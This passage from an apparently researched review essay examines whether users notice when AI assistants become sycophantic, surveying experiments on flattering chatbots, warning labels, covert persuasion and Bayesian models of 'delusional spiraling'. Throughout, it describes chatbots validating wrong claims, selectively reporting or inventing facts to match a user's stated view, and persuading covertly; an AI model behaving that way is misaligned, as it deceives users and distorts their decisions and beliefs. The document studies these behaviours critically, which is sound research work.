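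The evidence from Cheng and colleagues is weaker than it first looks. Their published article says that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. The preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, counts such remarks in what participants wrote about the AI afterwards. They appear in 7% of responses to the sycophantic AI and 8% of responses to the critical one, which is not a significant difference. Nobody had asked these participants about objectivity, so more of them may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down. But the count gives no sign that agreement made the AI seem more objective. In the live chats, both chatbots had been told which side to take, so neither was objective.

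The published version adds an experiment in which participants rated the adviser's objectivity directly. Those who thought the adviser objective were swayed more by its agreement. The main text does not compare the ratings of the sycophantic and critical advisers, so it leaves open whether agreement raises perceived objectivity.

### Why people choose the agreeable assistant

If users mistake agreement for rigour, those who choose an agreeable assistant should say they chose it for the quality of its advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 people in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. (Three of the team had earlier trained the warm models.) Each participant described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one set out several perspectives without taking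 a side, and one questioned their reasoning.

When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice.

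This does not fit easily with Rathje's result, probably because Ibrahim and colleagues let everyone try all three chatbots, while Rathje's participants tried only one. An agreeable assistant may seem unbiased until the user has talked to one that isn't agreeable. Voters on Chatbot Arena were likewise more consistent when they compared two answers. People who value objectivity may also have been more likely to choose the challenging chatbot in the first place.

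Another experiment by the same team comes closer to showing that users make this mistake. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic chatbot or the neutral one, then rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher for understanding, validation and giving them confidence about what to do next. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly, even though the neutral chatbot was designed to offer several perspectives and the sycophantic one to support the user's own. If the sycophantic chatbot did offer fewer new perspectives, its users did not rate it significantly lower on that measure.

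Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a related experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart reported in October 2026. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model's effects were similar to the validating chatbot's.

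These participants knew which chatbot made them think, but they liked the other one more. Someone can likewise prefer the easier of two gym classes without believing it makes them fitter.

People want agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot that was more sycophantic than their standard one, and participants liked it slightly less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines human preference data in which the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, and ties were common. The gap was often widest where the user deserved agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for being told one is right when one is.

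### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Agreement can look like rigour even to users who aren't vain. The simplest explanation is that someone who believes a claim will think an assistant is correct when it confirms that claim.

Suppose the café owner makes ten claims about her business and is confident of them all, but three are false. An assistant that is always right will dispute those three, so she will rate it 70% accurate, while she will rate one that agrees with everything 100% accurate. She has judged each answer honestly by what she knew, and only later events or someone else's evidence can correct her ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the related point that even a user who reasons flawlessly from sycophantic replies can grow more certain without getting closer to the truth.

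One student in the debugging experiment was sure that a model was not overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. The corrective chatbot replied, rightly, that it was. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot low for reliability because it had insisted on a problem that the student still did not believe in. Carro's experiment offers similar evidence, since the significant fall in self-reported trust in the sycophantic chatbot came among participants who had seen the correct answers.

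Agreement may also discourage users from checking answers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, mathematically model a user who does not know how reliable an assistant is in her field and a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable there as advertised. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic. If she checks all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what she believes. Users in the model get no pleasure from agreement, so their closer checking of surprising answers is enough to make sycophancy benefit the company.

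The model assumes but does not show that real users check in this way. Sun and Wang found that agreement left people less inclined to look for flaws, but they measured this with a questionnaire rather than by counting checks. Even so, this mechanism has the best support of the three from experiments with AI. A sharper test would be whether people who start out surer of a claim also trust the agreeing assistant more.

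### Ease as a sign of truth

People also tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether or not they were true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. The usual explanation is that true things tend to be familiar and familiar things are easy to process, so people use ease as a clue to truth.

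An AI assistant's answers are easy to take in. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, notes that chatbots' answers are often fluent and confident regardless of how accurate they are. An agreeable answer is easier still, because it repeats something the user already thinks. In *The “Double Bias” in Human-AI Interaction*, Pavlyk argues that politeness also makes a conversation feel effortless, and that users then fall back on quick, uncritical judgement.

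None of this shows that fluency makes people believe an assistant that has stopped challenging them. The classic experiments used single sentences about trivia, and Pavlyk offers only a hypothesis. Some newer results count against the idea. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants replies rewritten in a warmer, more casual style. The content of the replies affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the change in style made no significant difference to either.

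In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation more directly by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. So what makes sycophancy pleasant may have little to do with what makes it persuasive, and a dry assistant that listed only the facts in the user's favour could mislead just as badly.

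Fluency is a more plausible explanation of why people fail to notice. Both chatbots in the debugging experiment wrote fluent, well-organised answers, so a student who judged the chatbots by how well their answers read would have seen little difference. This is also an inference, since nobody varied how easy the answers were to read.

### The feeling of clarity

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a third explanation in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021). Nobody has time to look into everything, so people need a way to decide when they have thought enough about a question. Nguyen argues that they often rely on a feeling. When things fall into place and the next step seems obvious, they conclude that they have understood and move on.

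This is a reasonable shortcut as long as the feeling usually comes with real understanding. But the feeling can come without understanding, and anyone who can produce the feeling on purpose can get people to stop asking questions at a convenient point. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain everything at once, and the simple numerical scores that institutions use in place of complicated values. Someone who is persuaded by such a theory or relies on such a score does not feel that anything is missing, so they have no reason to go back and look.

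Nguyen was not writing about AI assistants, but the argument easily applies to them. A tidy, costed plan from an assistant for a second café makes the owner feel that the matter has been thought through. An objection about the bakery would have spoiled that feeling and kept her thinking. If Nguyen is right, the owner would overlook the missing objection and also stop thinking just when she might have come up with it herself.

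Ibrahim and colleagues provide the closest evidence. People who had talked to their sycophantic chatbot gave it higher ratings for certainty, defined in the questionnaire as confidence and clarity about next steps. In another experiment, with 592 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had already talked through their situation enough than users of the neutral one. The effect was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation), but that feeling is close to what Nguyen describes.

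People who feel they have settled a question do not necessarily stop discussing it, however. Over three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, and they felt no more certain of their views. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, conversation length did not differ significantly among the four personas. People averaged 3.28 exchanges with the strongly sycophantic persona and 3.57 with the objective one. The personas differed most in how often people lost confidence in their opinion, which happened in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the default. Being challenged may therefore make people less sure of their opinions without making them talk for longer.

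*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions in heavy AI users, suggests that the sense of being understood may itself capture a person's beliefs, whatever the assistant is validating. This is close to Nguyen's idea, but it is a proposal about an extreme group. For ordinary users, the claim that clarity ends inquiry is well argued but still needs to be tested experimentally.

### Chatbots that stay the same

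The obvious objection to all this evidence is that the experiments compare one fixed chatbot with another, while the worry is about an assistant that changes. Someone who has used an assistant for a year remembers how it used to behave. Most of these participants had no such memory, and having one may be what allowed people to recognise the GPT-4o update.

The objection is fair, but it does not apply equally to every study. Each student in the debugging experiment used both chatbots within 90 minutes, and because the researchers balanced the order, about half went from the corrective one to the sycophantic one. These students suddenly lost a lot of pushback, yet most of the group did not identify sycophancy as the difference. The program they were working on changed at the same time, which gave them another explanation. Outside the laboratory, the task usually changes too, because people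 rarely ask an updated assistant the question they asked the old one. Two of Sun and Wang's chatbots changed during the conversation, and participants' ratings showed little sign that they had noticed.

How researchers ask also matters. The students got an open question about differences, with no hint of what to look for. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people who had used one chatbot for three weeks to rate how much it validated and how much it challenged them, and the ratings matched the chatbots' instructions. So people can describe an assistant's manner when asked directly, but an ordinary user has to think of the question first.

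A proper test would give people an assistant that challenges them for several weeks, reduce the challenges for half of them without telling them, and then ask everyone what had changed. It isn't clear whether that half would notice. The contrast with the earlier weeks might make the loss easier to see. But users who remember being challenged may also conclude that the challenges stopped because their plans improved, an explanation that wasn't available to the participants in these experiments.

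## The case that noticing changes little

Noticing that an assistant has stopped challenging them protects users only if they then give its advice less weight, and by roughly the right amount. Some researchers doubt that they do, because agreement may sway even people who recognise it as sycophancy. Other evidence suggests that agreement does too little harm for noticing to matter much. These are nearly opposite claims about how powerful sycophancy is, and the experiments behind them mostly concern different kinds of decision.

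### Warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether knowing about a chatbot's sycophancy protects people from it. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another warned that the chatbot may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

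The plain AI label made no detectable difference to any outcome. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result with over 1,500 Americans. Most believed the label on a policy message, but the message moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Neither label gave people a reason to think the content was slanted.

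The two explicit warnings did change what people thought of the chatbot. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. At a d of 0.11, a random person who saw the warning would rate the chatbot less objective than a random person who didn't see it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

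| | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

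Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence. Their results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were right is nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity, and the main difference is that only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The 95% confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a useful benefit remains possible. The data rule out a benefit of that size only for willingness to repair the conflict, and only with the longer warning. Every participant also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

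Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. The two results make it plausible, though far from certain, that a general warning lowers people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot more than it reduces the chatbot's influence on them.

### Being told is not the same as noticing

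A banner that lowers perceived objectivity by a tenth of a standard deviation has not convinced many people that their own chatbot is flattering them. They may accept that chatbots flatter users and still think that this one is right about their situation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, since people readily believe that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. In the debugging experiment described earlier, most students who knew about sycophancy still missed it in their own conversations.

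Sycophancy blindness may extend to both the effects of flattery and the AI's lack of objectivity. Stanford (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, as saying that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Stanford also reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. That fits blindness, but neither chatbot in the live chats was objective, so equal ratings there were not clearly a mistake.

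The longer warning mentioned the harm but worked no better, which suggests that the missing knowledge wasn't about the effect. But the warning mentioned harm to people in general, and nobody has yet shown users how far a particular conversation moved them and then measured whether they moved back.

The warning studies therefore test the effect of general knowledge about flattery better than the effect of recognizing it in a particular reply. They suggest that a line of small print is unlikely to protect anyone, but they provide less evidence about a person who reads a reply and correctly thinks that the assistant would have praised any plan.

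### Warnings that do work

A warning can reduce an AI's influence in other circumstances. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that a language model can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

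The percentage makes the change sound larger than it was. Without a warning, people moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced this by about 2 points. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one with sycophantic chatbots, because influence fell while trust in generative AI did not change significantly. However, this was trust in the technology as a whole, not in the chatbot people had just used.

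The most likely reason for the difference is that the political chatbot nearly always argued against the participant. People who learn that an opponent may be manipulating them have an excuse to keep their existing opinion, whereas learning the same about an ally means having to give up a conclusion they welcomed.

Users who notice that an assistant is flattering them also have more work to do than users who notice that it is biased against their plans. If the assistant argues against the café owner's second shop and she decides it is biased, she can ignore it and carry on with her plan. If it approves of the shop and she decides it is flattering her, she can stop treating its approval as a reason to sign the lease, but she still hasn't thought of the bakery, which is a good reason to wait.

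Something like this may happen in personal conflicts. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI was significantly less likely than their non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. A banner about sycophancy does not supply that point of view. This would also explain why the warnings lowered trust more readily than they changed minds, but no experiment has tested the explanation by giving people the missing objection along with the warning.

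### Flattery that people see through

Flattery can work on people who know it is insincere. In "Insincere flattery actually works" (2010), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had people read a shop's leaflet that complimented their taste in clothes. The motive was obvious, and the readers discounted the compliments when they considered their opinion of the shop. But they also kept a more favourable first reaction, which showed when they had to answer quickly and predicted their later behaviour better than their considered opinion did.

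An AI's flattery might have a similar lingering effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and they suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings while a warning affects deliberate judgement. The analogy is limited, because the leaflet made people like a shop, whereas a sycophantic assistant makes them surer that they treated a friend fairly. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. If that holds generally, a warning that makes flattery less enjoyable leaves the more persuasive part, the one-sided facts, intact.

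### A rational user who knows

People may fail to correct for sycophancy because they are vain or in a hurry. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed those weaknesses by simulating a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

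1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure of the claim, she has a 70% chance of speaking for it and a 30% chance of speaking against it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called π, it gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
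4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which says how far a given piece of evidence should move a rational person.

A naive user thinks the chatbot is always impartial. She therefore multiplies her odds on a side by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) for every fact that supports it, and she is more than 99% sure once that side is ahead by twelve facts. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes that sure of something false within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with one that always flattered her, because the conversation amplified whichever opinion she voiced first.

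The chatbot can cause spirals without lying. Suppose it can report only true facts but chooses which of two to report. When the user voices the false view, it can report a fact that supports that view 64% of the time, because at least one of the two will do so that often. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. Spirals were less common when the chatbot was limited to true facts, but they still increased with π.

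The informed user knows how the chatbot works, so she can correct for its slant, but she has to estimate π as they talk. If she were certain that a truthful chatbot always picked the most flattering fact, she would multiply the odds she gives her view by only 1.3 when it agreed with her. She would divide them by 2.25 when it disagreed, since it would disagree only if it had found no fact that supported her view.

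This knowledge made spirals much rarer than for the naive user at every level of sycophancy (π). But they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards they became less common again, because the chatbot agreed so often that the user could detect its sycophancy. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot was harder to detect, and the informed user's risk kept rising as π rose.

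A user who reasons perfectly and knows the chatbot's method can only rarely be both very sure and wrong. If we average over all the values of π that she considers possible, the rules of probability imply that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases in risk can be small, but argue that they matter because so many people use chatbots. In their model, then, knowing the chatbot's method protects her very well, though not completely.

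Unlike the simulated user, real users don't know how reliable each fact is or which strategies the assistant might follow, and they rarely keep count of how often it agrees. On the other hand, the simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, while most people can ask someone else. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling anyway.

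The result about moderate sycophancy is probably the most useful one for ordinary users. Even an ideal reasoner is left unsure how much to discount an assistant that mixes real information with a moderate slant and never says anything false, whereas an assistant that agrees with everything is easy to discount.

### Agreement that does little harm

Noticing would also matter little if agreement hardly affected what people decide. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which a chatbot favoured each user's side but still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. It also made answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks that had a correct answer. People can still learn things they hadn't considered from a slanted adviser. About 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user, and choices converged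 more on tasks where that share was higher.

But that result compares a slanted assistant with no assistant. Someone whose assistant has stopped challenging them used to have a better one, so the relevant comparison is between the standard chatbot and the version that Conlon and Schwardmann prompted to be more sycophantic. With that version, the share of considerations against the user fell to 23%, and the convergence shrank from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy removed most of the chatbot's effect, though it left people no further apart than if they had used no AI. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale.

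Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a certain amount of flattery and correct for it, much as the informed user does in the simulations. Slant would then do little damage unless it went beyond what people are used to. As this predicts, participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than the others, though they may just be better at getting useful answers. If the suggestion is right, it counts against the idea that noticing changes little, because users would be safe only while their estimate of how much an assistant flatters them was roughly accurate, and an unannounced update could suddenly make it wrong.

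Evidence from politics is also mixed. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to strengthen people's views failed to do so, while chatbots instructed to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days. Naveed and Fain likewise found no detectable effect on opinions. An assistant that only praises a political view may not change it, but one that supplies one-sided facts, as some chatbots did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, may change it.

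### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments last minutes, but the worry is about months of use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 registered voters who used the researchers' own chatbot service for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

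The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a hypothetical proposal, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Participants who received the covert persuasion partly noticed it. They were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that the service was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 more inclined to say that it felt biased, but they trusted it about as much. The first two differences are small, about the size of those the warning labels produced, and suggest that either a few people became suspicious or many became slightly so.

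The open conversation is stronger evidence that recognising an attempt to persuade doesn't stop it from working. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than an unrelated chat on how likely it was to be an attempt to persuade them, yet its persuasive effect was ten times that of the covert persuasion. Recognising the attempt may have weakened the effect, as the warnings did in Orchinik and Rand's study, but a substantial effect remained.

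The small covert effect offers limited reassurance about an assistant that stops objecting. The chatbot could bring up a basic income only when a suitable topic arose, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. Even among those who received an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068, perhaps because the arguments were brief asides in conversations about something else. By contrast, an assistant can agree with its user in every conversation, on the subject the user has asked about. The covert chatbot also argued against people's opinions, so the experiment tests slow persuasion in general and not sycophancy.

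It does offer some evidence on whether small influences build up. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks, and people whose earlier conversations had more openings, and who therefore met more arguments, did not move further. The effect was 0.099 among people with an opening in the day before the final survey and 0.059 among those with one in the previous week. This pattern looks more like fading than accumulation, though the two groups weren't randomly assigned.

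### Why the results differ

Sycophancy seems to do most harm in personal disputes, where the assistant hears only one side, no answer can be checked, and the user wants to have been right. In many of the tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, such as estimating a tax bill, people had less reason to want a particular answer and the chatbot had useful facts to offer. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. The café owner's lease falls between these cases, because she has money at stake and figures to check but is also attached to the idea of the second shop.

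The outcomes differ too. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so the effects they measured include any self-doubt the critical assistant caused. The effects of sycophancy look milder in the comparison with no assistant. For someone whose assistant used to raise objections, the effect is probably somewhere between the two, because most assistants were never as critical as the one in that experiment.

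The evidence of harm comes mostly from questions people answered right after a single chat, so it is unclear how long the effects last. The effect of one agreeable conversation may wear off, as the effect of the covert arguments seems to have done. But the user could sign a lease or send an angry message before then.

### What noticing does change

Noticing most consistently affects whether people want to keep using the assistant. Both explicit warnings made participants less likely to say they would use the sycophantic chatbot again. In the covert persuasion experiment, people who had received the hidden arguments were 0.11 standard deviations less willing both to continue with the service and to recommend it to a friend. They had not used it noticeably less during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

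Leaving could protect people better than discounting does, because a different assistant might raise the objection the old one left out. Some of the Reddit users who complained about ChatGPT took their plans to a competitor. But the stated intentions to leave are weak, and none of these experiments tracked whether people left or what they chose instead. People who switch to an assistant that feels more honest also have to judge whether it challenges them more, and the ratings in these experiments suggest people are not very good at that.

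## What a user can learn about an assistant without outside feedback

A user who discounts an assistant's advice, or leaves it for another, has judged how well it challenges them. Often they can base this judgement only on the conversation, because outside feedback, meaning information from neither the user nor the assistant about whether an answer was right, may arrive months later or never. Views differ on whether users reliably notice when an assistant stops challenging them. If they do, the conversation must contain the evidence. If they mistake agreement for rigour, either the evidence isn't there or they misread it.

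### What a falling pushback rate can mean

The pushback rate depends on the user as well as the assistant. Let *e* be the share of the user's claims that are wrong, *h* the chance that the assistant challenges a wrong claim, and *f* the chance that it challenges a correct one. Then:

pushback rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 20% of what the café owner tells her assistant is wrong. The assistant challenges 80% of her errors and never objects to a correct claim, so it objects to 16% of her claims. If an update makes it challenge only 50% of her errors, this pushback rate falls to 10%. The rate also falls to 10% if the assistant stays the same and she improves until only 12.5% of her claims are wrong.

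The two cases differ in how many errors the assistant misses. At the start, it misses four errors in every hundred claims. That number rises to ten after the update but falls to between two and three after her own improvement. She needs to know this number, but nothing in the conversation marks the missed errors.

Unfounded objections also make the rate harder to interpret. If the assistant had also been challenging 7.5% of her correct claims, the rate would have started at 22%, and a fall to 16% might mean only that it had stopped making those unfounded objections. The rate can also stay at 16% through a real decline, if *h* falls to 50% while *f* rises from zero to 7.5%.

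A careful user can separate useful objections from quibbles by judging whether each one was sound. She still can't separate *e* from *h*, because she would have to find the missed errors herself to know how many there were. Counting over more exchanges would measure the fall more precisely without revealing its cause.

An assistant may challenge a user less often because she has become better informed or because the assistant has changed. A sudden drop suggests that the assistant has changed, since people rarely become much better informed overnight, but a gradual drop could have either cause.

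### How suspicious agreement should make her

Everyone is sometimes wrong, so a user should be somewhat suspicious of an assistant that never objects. She can use Bayes' rule to calculate how suspicious to be. Suppose a rigorous assistant agrees with 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while a sycophantic assistant agrees with 95% of both. A user who expects to be right 80% of the time should expect the rigorous assistant to agree with 80% of her claims (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%) and the sycophantic one to agree with 95%. Each agreement multiplies the odds that her assistant is rigorous by 80/95, or 0.84. Ten agreements in a row multiply those odds by 0.18.

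The result depends heavily on how often she expects to be right:

| How often the user expects to be right | Agreement she expects from the rigorous tool | Effect of ten agreements on the odds that the tool is rigorous | Chance that it is rigorous, if she began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | × 0.02 | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | × 0.18 | 15% |
| 95% | 91% | × 0.67 | 40% |
| 100% | 95% | × 1 | 50% |

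Overconfidence makes it harder for a user to notice that an assistant has stopped challenging her. A user who is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time would need about 43 agreements in a row to become as suspicious as she should be after ten. A user who thinks she is never wrong learns nothing from agreement, because she expects an assistant that challenges mistakes to agree with her as often as one that always agrees.

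The first row could describe claims on which a user does little better than guessing. Ten agreements with her guesses are much stronger evidence of sycophancy than ten agreements with her firm beliefs. Agreement with a planted error, which she knows is wrong, is stronger evidence still. A single such agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is not sycophantic by 0.21.

These calculations are optimistic about how much the user can learn, because they assume that she knows how often a rigorous tool would agree and they compare two very different tools. For the user who expects to be right 80% of the time, ten agreements would only halve the odds that her tool is rigorous if the alternative were a moderately sycophantic tool that let half of false claims through.

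Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideal reasoner who had the knowledge that real users lack. On average, her estimate of how often the chatbot flattered her followed the actual rate. When it flattered her nearly all the time, she learned to ignore it and stayed close to 50% on her question, so she avoided a false belief but learned almost nothing about what was true.

The simulations also show that a user can detect sycophancy from how often the chatbot's facts support what she has just said. Chandra and colleagues included a chatbot that made up facts at random, whatever the user had said. When fabrication was very frequent, the informed user found the random chatbot harder to detect than the sycophantic one, because the sycophantic one invented facts that agreed with her. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts agrees with her less often. With the model's numbers, if the user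 voices each side equally often, an impartial chatbot reports a fact on her side 50% of the time. One that always flatters does so 100% of the time if it can invent facts and 74% of the time if it can't.

A user has to vary the opinion she expresses to see that the replies follow it. The simulated user does this automatically, because she sometimes argues for the side she thinks is less likely. A café owner who wants to open a second shop, however, probably argues for it every time.

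### Why a source can't certify itself

Philosophers who study knowledge call a closely related problem bootstrapping. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge matched the tank on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

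Roxanne's reasoning seems to go wrong somewhere, even if the gauge is accurate. Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because each of Roxanne's steps seems justified under that theory. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* recounts his version, in which someone looks at a series of coloured cards, takes each to be the colour it looks, and concludes that their colour vision is reliable.

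One account of what is wrong comes from Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*. He defines a "no-lose investigation" of a claim by three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not give her justification for believing the claim false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

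Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification lets an inquiry support a claim if it couldn't also have counted against it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if not. The tales happen to be true, but the king is no better informed than before, because he would have heard convincing tales either way.

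A user who accepts an assistant's answers and counts each one as a success is in Roxanne's position, as is one who asks the assistant whether it has been honest and believes the reply. The king's case is closer to sycophancy, except that he knows he will hear nothing unwelcome, whereas the café owner may think her assistant would have objected to a bad plan. Her inquiry has the same defect as his, but she is not in a position to see it. It is therefore not "no-lose" by Titelbaum's definition, which depends on what the investigator knows.

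Some philosophers do not think bootstrapping must be ruled out whatever the consequences. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules it out leads to scepticism, because a person who must verify every source before trusting it can never begin. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, similarly objects that requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn from it over-intellectualises knowledge. Both points have force for eyesight, which nobody can do without, but less for an assistant, because a user can compare its answers with other sources.

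That comparison has to be independent, and Titelbaum notes that philosophers have explained very little about what independence requires. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. The closest a user can come is to check the assistant's answer against what she already knows, but this works only if the answer doesn't depend on what she has told the assistant. If Roxanne's gauge displayed whatever she had just read off the dipstick, the two would always match, and the match wouldn't show that the gauge was accurate.

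### Judging advisers by one's own confidence

People can judge an adviser surprisingly well without feedback when the adviser's answers are independent of their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) showed 46 people two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which box held more. Participants answered, stated their confidence, heard one of four recorded advisers and then gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, only one adviser's confidence was a guide to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

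Participants with and without feedback were both influenced more by accurate advisers and by advisers whose confidence indicated whether they were right. The two groups did not differ significantly, but each had only 23 people. In the group without feedback, the advisers' quality clearly affected how far people changed their answers, but its effect on their explicit ratings of trust fell just short of significance.

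Participants can use agreement to tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback. With two options, a participant and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the participant is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser with probability *b*, they agree with probability *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people refine this judgment by giving agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer, using confidence in place of feedback.

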